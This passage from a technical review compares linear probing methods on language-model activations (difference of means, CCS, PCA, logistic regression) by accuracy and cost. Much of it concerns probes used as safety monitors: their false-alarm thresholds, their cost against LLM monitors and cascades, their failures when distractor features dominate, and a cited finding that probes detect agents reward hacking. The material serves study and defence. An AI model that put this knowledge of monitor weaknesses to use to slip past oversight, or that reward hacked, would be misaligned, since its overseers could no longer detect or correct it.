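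These gaps are largest in roughly the first 1% of training and later close on several tasks. For a finished model, output rows are a reasonable first try when the property corresponds to a choice between two words. If they fail, the model may still encode the property along another direction.

### Probes calculated from a fitted encoder

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) calculate probes from a theory of how activations combine words with their roles in a sentence. A formula gives the probes' weights, but the researchers first have to train a model that the formula depends on.

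In the theory, each word has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The matrix for a sentence is the sum of f rᵀ over its words. Suppose that "actor" is (1, 0), "chef" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Then "the actor will see the chef", leaving out the verb, is [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and swapping the two people gives [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Multiplying either matrix by the subject role's vector, (1, 0), recovers the subject, which is "actor" (1, 0) for the first sentence and "chef" (0, 1) for the second.

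To connect this to a real model, Zhang and McCoy train an encoder to predict the model's activation from a sentence's words and their roles. They specify the subject, verb and object of every sentence by hand, and gradient descent finds the word vectors, the role vectors and a linear map from the sentence matrix to the activation. A probe for the subject then undoes the linear map, extracts the subject's vector and compares it with each word's vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single matrix of probe weights.

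The method therefore needs both labels and training. It uses more annotation than an ordinary subject probe, which needs only the subjects labelled, but one encoder provides probes for subject, verb and object. In three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the calculated probes largely matched trained ones at identifying all three roles. All the sentences had the same form, with 77 occupations and five verbs. The match supports the theory of how these sentences are represented.

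### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is a yes-no question written out twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) use these pairs in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. One version is true and the other is false, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.

The two activations also differ simply because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Then, for each question, they subtract the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation. If truth has a direction, these differences should point one way when the answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no.

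The simplest way to find the direction is principal component analysis (PCA), a direct calculation that gives the direction along which the differences vary most. To see what this assumes, suppose that the difference for question i is

Dᵢ = sᵢt + aᵢv.

Here t is the truth direction and sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the answer. The vector v, at right angles to t, represents some other feature, and aᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on it. If both features are evenly split and unrelated, the variance is ‖t‖² along t and ‖v‖² along v. PCA picks t only if t is longer. If t has length 1 and v has length 2, the top component is v and the probe does no better than chance at answering the questions.

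An uneven mix of yes and no answers makes this worse. If a share π of the answers are yes, the variance along t after centring is only 4π(1 − π)‖t‖², which is zero when all the answers are yes. When 90% are yes, the variance is 36% of its value in a balanced set, so weaker features can displace truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

CCS uses the same centred pairs but fits a probe to them. The probe assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, using the same formula as a logistic regression. An optimiser then minimises the average of

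(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, rewards it for giving one of the two texts a probability near zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
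| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Burns and colleagues run the optimiser from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, about a point more than the top principal component (70.1%), which can be calculated without this search. Both label-free methods were more accurate than asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers (67.2%), but less accurate than logistic regression with labels (83.7%).

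Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain why the two give such similar results. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with each part of the loss removed in turn. On statements about the locations of cities, full CCS was 99% accurate, the confidence loss alone gave 98% and the consistency loss alone gave 70%. The confidence loss is low when activations lie far along the probe's direction, so it favours directions with high variance, much as PCA does. The consistency loss is low even for directions along which activations barely vary, because every probability is then close to 0.5.

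They propose looking for directions that are consistent relative to their variance, meaning that the two scores in a pair nearly cancel when added but are individually large. Finding the direction with the smallest ratio of summed to individual scores is an eigenvalue problem, so it can be solved directly, without a random start. When the researchers read the activation at the final full stop, this solution was 99% accurate on the city statements, compared with a median of 98% for CCS and 51% for the top principal component. On Amazon reviews the figures were 93%, 93% and 53%. For a direct calculation on contrast pairs, this method is therefore worth trying before relying on PCA.

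CCS's accuracy also varied a lot between random starts on some datasets. On one set of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies the other, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. On RTE, a harder dataset that tests the same skill, it averaged 54%. Schouten and Bloem attribute such failures to datasets whose pairs don't isolate a single contrasting feature.

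### Which end is true?

Neither PCA nor CCS determines which end of its direction means true. If v is a principal component, so is −v. In the table above, a probe that outputs (0.9, 0.1) has the same CCS loss as one that outputs (0.1, 0.9), so a probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong are equally good solutions.

The two solutions fit the unlabelled data equally well, so choosing between them requires outside information, and in practice researchers use labels. Burns and colleagues calculate the test accuracy for both solutions and report the higher figure. That figure can't fall below 50%, so it overstates the accuracy of a useless probe. A probe that guesses at random will average about 52% on 400 test examples and 59% on 20.

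A few labelled examples are enough to tell which end of a direction means true. If the direction sorts 80% of statements correctly, a majority vote of five labelled examples picks the right end 94% of the time. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to do this without labels in principle, using conjunctions. If two unrelated statements are each true half the time, both are true only a quarter of the time, so most conjunctions should fall at the false end. This works only if the direction tracks truth and the model also represents the truth of conjunctions.

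### Pairs written by a language model

A researcher who can describe a concept can ask a language model to write the examples. In *Retrieval is Enough*, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini does this to detect a given concept, such as references to JSON, a data format. It writes 25 sentences in minimal pairs with and without the concept, passes them through the model under study and takes the difference in mean activations as the direction. A new text's score is the highest dot product between this direction and the activation of any of its tokens.

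This method still uses labels, although no person assigns them. The instruction to write one sentence with the concept and one without it determines each sentence's class, so the direction's sign is known from the start. The method relies on the writer understanding the concept and on the paired sentences not differing in other ways, such as length or formality. The researcher can check by reading all the sentences, since there are only 25.

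The agent was tested on ten concepts in Gemma-2-9B, with two kinds of negative example. Random negatives are on other subjects. Hard negatives are on a related subject but avoid the concept, such as code that handles data without JSON.

| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from model-written pairs | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
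| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and a sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break activations down into a small number of features. Training either one takes far more resources than writing 25 sentences, so this is a strong result for the cheap direction. The hard-negative scores are less certain, because each concept has only two to eight hard negatives. The comparison also leaves out a probe trained on real labelled examples of each concept, so we can't tell how much accuracy is lost by using synthetic pairs.

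Truth is a harder case than JSON. A model can reliably write true and false statements only about facts it can recall correctly, so its mistakes become errors in the labels. This is especially a problem when checking answers that neither people nor the model can evaluate.

### When another feature is more prominent than truth

Contrast pairs avoid this dependence on a writer's knowledge, but the CCS loss isn't specific to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-no feature of the questions. Suppose a feature h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both parts of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such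 feature, or that the optimiser will find it. Which feature the probe picks up depends on what is prominent in the activations.

They tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, PCA separated the prompts by the added word and predicted whether the review was positive no better than chance. CCS found the added word from only some random starts. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the label-free probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

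Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, extend these tests to more natural distractions. They compare CCS, PCA and several prompting methods with a supervised probe they treat as a ceiling, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy on the correct labels for the target task. They also include an "easy-to-hard" probe, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied to the target task. Even the label-free probes get some help from labels, because the researchers choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC and the layer where CCS works best on the unmodified maths problems.

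The maths problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the task is to say which of two solutions is correct. In one version, the prompt mentions that a professor agrees with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In others, one solution has odd punctuation or is in a different tense. The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with odd punctuation, and within 2 with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model's activations.

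Stating the task in the prompt often didn't help. LIAR is a collection of political statements labelled for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components. But when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in a set of online comments, the same ensembles' predictions matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness, so they aren't a dependable fix.

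The study also varied the mix of correct and incorrect examples in the training data. CCS and PCA got worse when every maths solution was correct, as expected from the variance calculation for contrast pairs. But when every solution was incorrect, both methods did at least as well as on balanced data. The calculation doesn't explain this result, and it surprised the researchers.

A more practical test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method without labels for the task got above 0.75. On the 8B model, the easy-to-hard probe scored 0.67. Labels from an unrelated easy task can therefore help more than unlabelled examples of the real task, but this depends on the model.

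Label-free probes were also poor at signalling when a question had no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions and measured how much of the variance in the scores came from the maths. A value of 50% means the scores for both kinds of statement have the same distribution, and higher is better. Every method without labels for the task scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, reports that one prompting method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

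Without labels, a researcher has no direct way to notice any of these failures. Even 20 labelled examples from the real task would help. A probe that is right 90% of the time will get at least 15 right in 99% of samples. Guessing does so in only 2% of samples, or 4% if the researcher also uses the examples to choose the direction's sign.

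## Where the costs fall

Building and using a probe involves labelling examples, running the model to collect activations, fitting and tuning the probe, scoring new text, and validating the scores. A difference of means takes far less arithmetic to fit than a logistic regression, but fitting either one takes almost no compute. The important savings are in labelling, tuning and, for some label-free methods, data collection. A separate and much larger saving can come from using any probe as a monitor instead of a second language model.

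### Collecting activations and fitting

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that a language model does about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or 8 × 10¹⁵ for a dataset of 5,000 examples with 100 tokens each. Their formula also has a term that grows with the square of the text's length, but at 100 tokens it adds less than 0.2%.

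Computing a difference of means only requires adding up 5,000 lists of 4,096 numbers. Each pass of a logistic regression goes through the same lists twice, once to score the examples and once to work out how to change the weights.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Collecting the activations | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Difference of means | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Logistic regression, 100 passes | about 10¹⁰ |
| Shrinkage LDA | 2 × 10¹¹ |
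| Scoring one activation | 8 × 10³ |

Using a difference of means instead of a logistic regression cuts the total computation by about one part in a million. Shrinkage LDA takes about 20 times as much arithmetic as the logistic regression, nearly all of it to estimate the covariance.

Reported times suggest that collecting activations takes up nearly all the time needed to train a probe. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, trained logistic-regression probes on GPT-2 activations to detect toxic comments, using 2,000 comments and a laptop. Each run took about four minutes, almost all of it spent collecting activations. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, took 14 to 50 minutes, depending on the model, to collect activations for 15,090 responses and fit a probe. Forward passes averaged 60 milliseconds for the smallest model and 198 for the largest. At those speeds, 15,090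 passes take 15 to 50 minutes, which leaves almost no time for fitting.

Saving one activation per layer for each example means storing 5,000 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, or 1.3 GB at two bytes each. The researcher can then try other layers and probes without running the model again. Saving every token's activations would take 131 GB, which is still affordable, since McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB for less than $10 a month.

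Fitting a probe can take a lot of time and memory when it reads every token separately. McKenzie and colleagues spent up to two hours on one GPU training probes on activations they had already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts of up to a million tokens. At a width of 4,096, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt would fill 8 GB. Training an attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. A difference of means and a logistic regression on each prompt's average activation both avoid this problem, because they need only one list of numbers per prompt.

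Collecting data takes more compute if the model has to write the examples as well as read them. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), generating completions took more compute than any other step. Some label-free methods avoid nearly all of this computation. A direction from the output layer needs no forward passes, and class-name directions for five countries need five very short ones. At 20 tokens each, the 25 model-written sentences in *Retrieval is Enough* would total 500 tokens, a thousandth of the dataset above.

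### Labels

If a person takes a minute to label an example, labeling 5,000 examples takes about 83 hours. A difference of means and a logistic regression use the same kind of labels, so the difference of means reduces the cost of labeling only if it reaches acceptable accuracy with fewer labels.

The cost depends more on the source of the labels than on the choice between these two methods. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label their short attack prompts. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write and label a training set in about three hours, and they hand-checked samples of the labels it gave their evaluation data.

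Cheap labels can produce worse probes if they come from a different task. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes to detect answers that the accompanying source documents didn't support. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 with 15,090 human-labelled responses. Probes trained on at least 100,000 automatically labelled answers, without source documents, reached only 0.642 to 0.723. The two sets of probes also differed in layer and numerical precision, among other things. The probes trained on automatic labels scored 0.08 to 0.21 lower than probes of more similar design trained on human labels.

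### Tuning

Unlike a difference of means, a logistic regression requires choosing a penalty strength. Trying 11 strengths with five-fold cross-validation at all 32 layers takes 1,760 fits, but these use only about 0.2% of the compute needed to collect the activations. The bigger drawbacks are that comparing settings requires labelled examples and that the chosen setting may be a poor one.

Poorly chosen training settings can make a probe perform much worse. With a default penalty, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes separated their training examples almost perfectly but scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data. Tuning the penalty raised the scores to between 0.886 and 0.900. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe with settings designed for much larger probes. Its median AUROC across a group of public datasets was 0.814, while an earlier logistic regression had scored 0.944.

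A good default can avoid most of the search. Rathmayr and colleagues reduced each activation to its 512 main components before fitting and kept the default penalty. Their probes came within 0.01 of the tuned ones. They had picked 512 by looking at test results, but 256 and 1,024 worked almost as well. Shrinkage LDA also avoids a search, but all these methods still require choosing a layer and token position.

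Kramár and colleagues trained each of their main probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. A difference of means has no starting point, and a penalised logistic regression has only one best solution, so neither needs repeated starts. A difference of means therefore avoids this repeated training only in comparison with attention probes and neural networks.

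### Scoring new text

Both methods score an activation with one dot product. In the 8-billion-parameter example, this takes about 8,000 operations, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for the model to process one token. Rathmayr and colleagues standardise each activation, reduce it to 512 components and apply a logistic regression, but these steps combine into a single direction and offset, so scoring still takes one dot product. Scoring takes less than half a millisecond.

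Reading the activation also takes little time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay when the model handled one input at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight. Khatri timed the probe calculation itself on a laptop running GPT-2. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per generated token, about 2.7% of the time the model took. The share could be higher on a GPU, where the model runs much faster.

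The larger expense is engineering, which an operator needs whichever direction the probe uses. Software for serving language models processes tokens from many users together, and their positions in the batch change at every step, so a monitor has to match each activation to its user. Khatri's library for doing this has about 10,800 lines of code. Its connection to vLLM, a widely used serving system, relies on undocumented internals and supports only one minor version. For some models in vLLM, an obvious way of reading activations captures the output of one component instead of the full activation, so the probe would get the wrong numbers.

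### Validation

Suppose an operator will accept false alarms on at most 1% of harmless conversations and wants 95% confidence of staying within that limit. The most cautious approach is to set the threshold above the score of every harmless example in a validation set. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, the chance of no alarms in m independent examples is 0.99ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 299. A 5% limit needs 59 examples, and a 10% limit needs 29.

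*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses a rule of this kind. One of its datasets had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few for the rule to set a threshold for either a 5% or a 10% limit. In another, 100 examples were enough to set a threshold for the 10% limit, but that threshold flagged 18.7% of the harmless test examples. This may have been due to chance or to differences between the validation and test examples. The data requirements are the same for both kinds of probe because they depend only on the scores.

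Operators also need to know which changes to the system require new validation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions. For probes that read the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. Rathmayr and colleagues, however, lost between 0.02 and 0.16 AUROC when they accidentally used a different precision from the one in training, and they don't say which precisions were involved. That omission matters because some changes have larger effects than others. Compressing a model's weights to four bits, for example, changes its activations more than ordinary rounding does. A quick check after any change of precision is therefore sensible.

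### Compared with a second language model

A language model used as a monitor has to read the whole text, while a probe can reuse activations that the monitored model computes anyway. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. The best probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models, of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, with about a millionth of the computation, which is why they claim savings of "six orders-of-magnitude". That figure excludes the computation needed to produce the activations and train the probes.

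A monitor with N parameters does about 2N operations per token, and a linear probe does about 2d, where d is the width of the monitored model, so the ratio of monitor operations to probe operations is about N/d. For an 8-billion-parameter monitor and a model of width 8,192, the ratio is about 980,000. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter monitor with probes on a model of width 5,120. It reports a ratio of 760,000, close to the 780,000 that the formula gives.

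The saving in total computation is much smaller. An 8-billion-parameter monitor uses about 11% as much computation per token as the 70-billion-parameter model it watches, so replacing it with a probe saves about a tenth of the combined computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Such a classifier would add only about 2% to the computation.

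The saving is larger when the alternative monitor is large or rereads the same text. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if the monitor rereads the whole conversation after each message, the cost grows with the square of the number of messages. A conversation of 20 messages of 500 tokens each contains 10,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads it after every message processes 105,000, unless it can reuse its earlier work. Any reasoning the monitor writes adds to the cost.

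Probes save compute, but they are often less accurate than text monitors. With false alarms held to 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. In Guan and colleagues' tests on complete responses, the text monitor had an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.971 for a probe that averages over a moving window of tokens. While responses were still being written, the text monitor caught 95% of the harmful ones and the probe caught 91%, but the probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe responses, compared with 5.8% for the text monitor.

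### Cascades

A cascade uses a probe to score every text and a language model to check the uncertain cases. If all texts are the same length and the probe sends a tenth of them to the language model, running the language model costs a tenth as much as it would on every text.

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds. It treats prompts that score below the lower one as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best version had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They report sending 8% of prompts to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts were the same length, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the reported cost requires the prompts sent to be either fewer than 8% or shorter than average. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap,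 so the evidence that the cascade saves money is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

McKenzie and colleagues instead send the conversations closest to the median probe score to the language model and average the two scores. A cascade that ran a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on 40% of conversations performed as well as running that model on all of them. However, half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score was near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. If only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the median conversation is probably obviously harmless, and an operator would need a different rule for choosing which conversations to send.

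A cascade can't correct a case that the probe confidently labels harmless, so the probe's quality still matters. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a linear probe on the average activation missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, while the attention probe they selected missed 3%. That probe has ten attention heads and a small neural network with layers 100 units wide. On activations of width 4,096, it would do about 840,000 operations per token, roughly 100 times as many as a linear probe but only about 1/20,000 of what an 8-billion-parameter model does. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to choose a linear probe over a more accurate one.

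### When the activations aren't free

The saving of six orders of magnitude in compute disappears if another model has to run just to produce the activations. This happens when the monitored model is available only through an interface that returns text but no activations.

Rathmayr and colleagues designed their probe for this situation. A separate model, which they call the observer, reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer, and the probe scores the observer's activations. The observer's forward pass takes 60 to 198 milliseconds and the probe's dot product takes less than half a millisecond, so running the observer takes almost all the time.

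Asking the observer directly whether the answer is supported also takes one forward pass, so using the probe instead saves essentially no compute. The probes were more accurate, scoring 0.879 to 0.894, while the observers' own answers scored 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap. A conventional text classifier with 396 million parameters scored 0.864 and took 81 milliseconds. The probe on the smallest observer scored slightly higher, at 0.879, and took about a quarter less time, at 60 milliseconds.

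The observer can need more computation than the model it checks. In one experiment, Guan and colleagues passed responses from a 14-billion-parameter model through a 32-billion-parameter one to use a probe trained on the larger model. Running the larger model takes about 2.3 times as many operations per token as running the smaller one.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the cost claims on its website. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), it calls using a second language model to detect cheating by AI agents "slow and prohibitively expensive". Goodfire found its own signal for cheating with a difference of means. In an October 2025 account of detecting personal information for Rakuten, an internet company, it reports that probes cost 10 to 500 times less than language-model judges of similar accuracy. Those probes read a separate "sidecar"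 model, which may explain why the saving is so far below millionfold.

Contrast pairs have the same problem. A direction built from them takes no more compute to apply than any other, but scoring a question as Burns and colleagues do requires running both versions of it through the model. Ordinary use of the model doesn't produce the activations for those versions, so although the method needs no labels, it can add two forward passes to every question it checks unless the system can reuse its work on the shared part of the text.

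## How much accuracy the cheap direction gives up on familiar data

Fitting a logistic regression takes so little compute that a difference of means is worth using only if it is nearly as accurate or needs fewer labels. On familiar data, meaning test examples from the same dataset as the training examples, its AUROC ranges from equal to the regression's to more than 0.1 lower. Lee and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, comparing several ways of detecting hallucinations from the same activations.

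### The cost in false alarms

The experiments used three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. The datasets pair factual answers with hallucinated ones, and the models read these answers instead of generating their own. Each probe used the activation at the last token. Five-fold cross-validation left 3,300 to 16,000 examples for training each time.

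| Probe | AUROC | Estimated false alarms when catching 90% of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference alone | 0.834 | 46% |
| Mean difference and four further directions | 0.891 | 32% |
| Shrinkage LDA | 0.920 | 24% |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 | 22% |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 | 14% |

The AUROCs are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The last column assumes that both classes have Gaussian scores with the same spread. In that case d′, the gap between the class averages in standard deviations, equals √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC). Catching 90% of hallucinations requires a threshold 1.28 standard deviations below their average score, so the false-alarm rate is

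Φ(1.28 − d′).

The mean difference alone has a d′ of 1.37 and would wrongly flag Φ(−0.09), or 46%, of factual answers. The penalised logistic regression has a d′ of 2.35 and would catch the same share of hallucinations while wrongly flagging 14% of factual answers, about a third as many.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses the same Gaussian formula to predict the AUROC of linear probes, but real scores are only roughly Gaussian. Lee and colleagues tested nine combinations and rejected an exact Gaussian shape in all of them. They also report that raising the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.954 cut false alarms by 15% to 20% at 90% detection. The formula predicts a 23% cut, which is close enough for a rough comparison.

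The difference is larger for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the same assumption gives detection rates of 17% for the mean difference and 51% for the penalised logistic regression. These figures are less certain because they depend on the tails of the two distributions.

The penalised logistic regression scored higher in every combination, by between 0.088 and 0.156. The figure of 0.834 may slightly understate what a mean difference can achieve. The researchers measured it at the layer where logistic regression worked best, which may not be the best layer for δ. They also standardised each coordinate first, so a difference of means on the original activations could score higher or lower. Another of Lee and colleagues' tables lists a mean-difference method at 0.893 on TruthfulQA, where δ alone averages 0.818 in the main results. The mismatch may arise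 because the other table reports five-dimensional versions of its methods, and δ with four further directions averages 0.890 on TruthfulQA.

The benefit of the penalty is also uncertain. It is 0.024 AUROC in the main results, but a different table lists unpenalised logistic regression at 0.950, which would reduce the benefit to 0.002. In a test on chat-tuned versions of the models, strengthening the penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.001 raised the AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, which supports the larger figure.

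### Is the signal one-dimensional?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal is "overwhelmingly dominated by a single mean-shift component". Part of their evidence is the fall to 0.499 after removing δ, but the equal-means theorem guarantees such a fall for any linear readout, however many dimensions the signal has.

The table of AUROCs is better evidence, and it supports a weaker claim. The mean difference δ alone achieves 74% of the penalised logistic regression's improvement over guessing (0.334 out of 0.452). The remaining 26% accounts for the threefold difference in false alarms. Logistic regression also scores activations along a single direction, and that direction is clearly more accurate than δ.

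The researchers would have to train a nonlinear probe on the activations after removing δ to find out whether the removal eliminates all the information about hallucinations. They trained a neural network only on the intact activations, where its AUROC was within 0.002 of the logistic regression's in all nine combinations. This suggests that a nonlinear probe adds little while δ is present. Some information could still survive the removal in a nonlinear form, for instance if hallucinated answers had more widely spread activations.

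Lee and colleagues argue that the two classes have similar spread, because the variances along each class's 20 main components have a correlation above 0.96. But both lists of variances run from largest to smallest, so they would correlate strongly even if one class varied much more than the other. The classes could also vary in different directions even if their lists were identical.

### Layers and LayerMix

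In these experiments, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of layer. Logistic regression averaged 0.918 even at a random layer or the last one, compared with 0.834 for δ. The best layer varied with the model and the dataset, and for Llama it was 12, 13 or 14.

Lee and colleagues' LayerMix method, which averages the probes from the five best layers, beat the middle layer by a statistically significant margin in eight of the nine combinations. Scoring the layers and training the final probes took about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples. Averaging every layer gave 0.944, compared with 0.954 for LayerMix, so selecting layers helped.

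The researchers also tried selecting layers by Cohen's d, which measures the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within the classes. The selected layers were scattered, and the result was 0.943. This suggests that a layer with a large gap doesn't always work well for logistic regression, and that a layer that works well may not have a large gap.

Probes did better on larger models. Across 25 models, the best-layer AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.865 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B. These results cover logistic regression and LayerMix but not the mean difference, so they don't show whether the gap between the mean difference and trained probes narrows with model size.

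### Label-free methods on the same data

δ was the weakest of the main supervised methods but did much better than the label-free ones. CCS averaged 0.537, barely above guessing. The best label-free method, asking the model how likely an answer was to be true, averaged 0.660. It scored 0.812 on HaluEval-Dialogue, not far below δ's 0.866, but only 0.621 on TruthfulQA and 0.548 on FaithDial.

Some of these methods would probably score higher in other settings. Lee and colleagues point out that several of the methods they tested were designed for text the model is generating, whereas their datasets contain ready-made answers. The main experiments also used base models, which have no training in following instructions and may be poor at judging answers on request.

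### Other tasks

The ranking of the methods changes on other tasks. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives models conflicting instructions from the system and the user, then predicts from the last token of the prompt which one the model will follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, δ reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 81%, compared with 92% for a fitted logistic regression probe. Correcting δ for the within-class covariance, which is also a direct calculation, raised its accuracy to 97%. Each figure is for the method's best layer (14 for δ, 20 for logistic regression and 26 for corrected δ). These differences support the suspicion that measuring δ at another method's best layer puts it at a disadvantage.

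δ loses almost no accuracy on other tasks. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), δ and a trained linear probe both averaged 0.946 on AxBench, which tests whether a method can tell which texts contain a named concept, with 144 labelled texts per concept. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, single directions had essentially the same AUROC as a full logistic regression at telling reasoning from memorisation. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found only small differences between δ and logistic regression on medical questions, except in one style of writing, where δ was 0.070 better.

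The difficulty of the task may explain some of this variation. When δ separates the classes by four standard deviations, its AUROC is 0.998, so no correction can add more than 0.002. At a separation of one standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.76, so a correction could add up to 0.24. The gain also depends on the within-class covariance, so difficulty can't explain all of the variation.

### Why few labels favour the simpler estimate

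A researcher can estimate δ without knowing how the coordinates vary together, whereas LDA and logistic regression both correct for this. With few examples, these two methods will also correct for correlations that arose by chance.

For Gaussian classes we can calculate how much this costs LDA without shrinkage. Suppose a researcher knows δ exactly but has to estimate Σ from n examples in k dimensions, with n larger than k. On average, her direction keeps a fraction of about

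1 − k/n

of the ideal direction's squared separation, d′². With twice as many examples as dimensions, she loses half.

In the hallucination experiments, d′ was 1.37 for δ and 2.35 for penalised logistic regression. If logistic regression is close to ideal, δ keeps (1.37/2.35)², or 34%, of the squared separation. LDA without shrinkage overtakes δ once 1 − k/n exceeds 0.34, which takes about 1.5 examples per dimension, or about 6,200 examples for a width of 4,096. Reducing the activations to 100 components first would lower this to about 150 examples, provided the signal was not lost. Shrinkage and L2 penalties also reduce the number required, which helps explain why logistic regression did well on TruthfulQA with 3,300 training examples. The calculation leaves out errors in δ, which affect both methods.

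Lee and colleagues saw a similar crossover with partial least squares (PLS), which reduces the activations to a few directions before classifying them. The first of these directions is δ. With up to 200 labels, PLS with three directions beat full logistic regression, but logistic regression was ahead from 500. The comparison didn't include δ alone.

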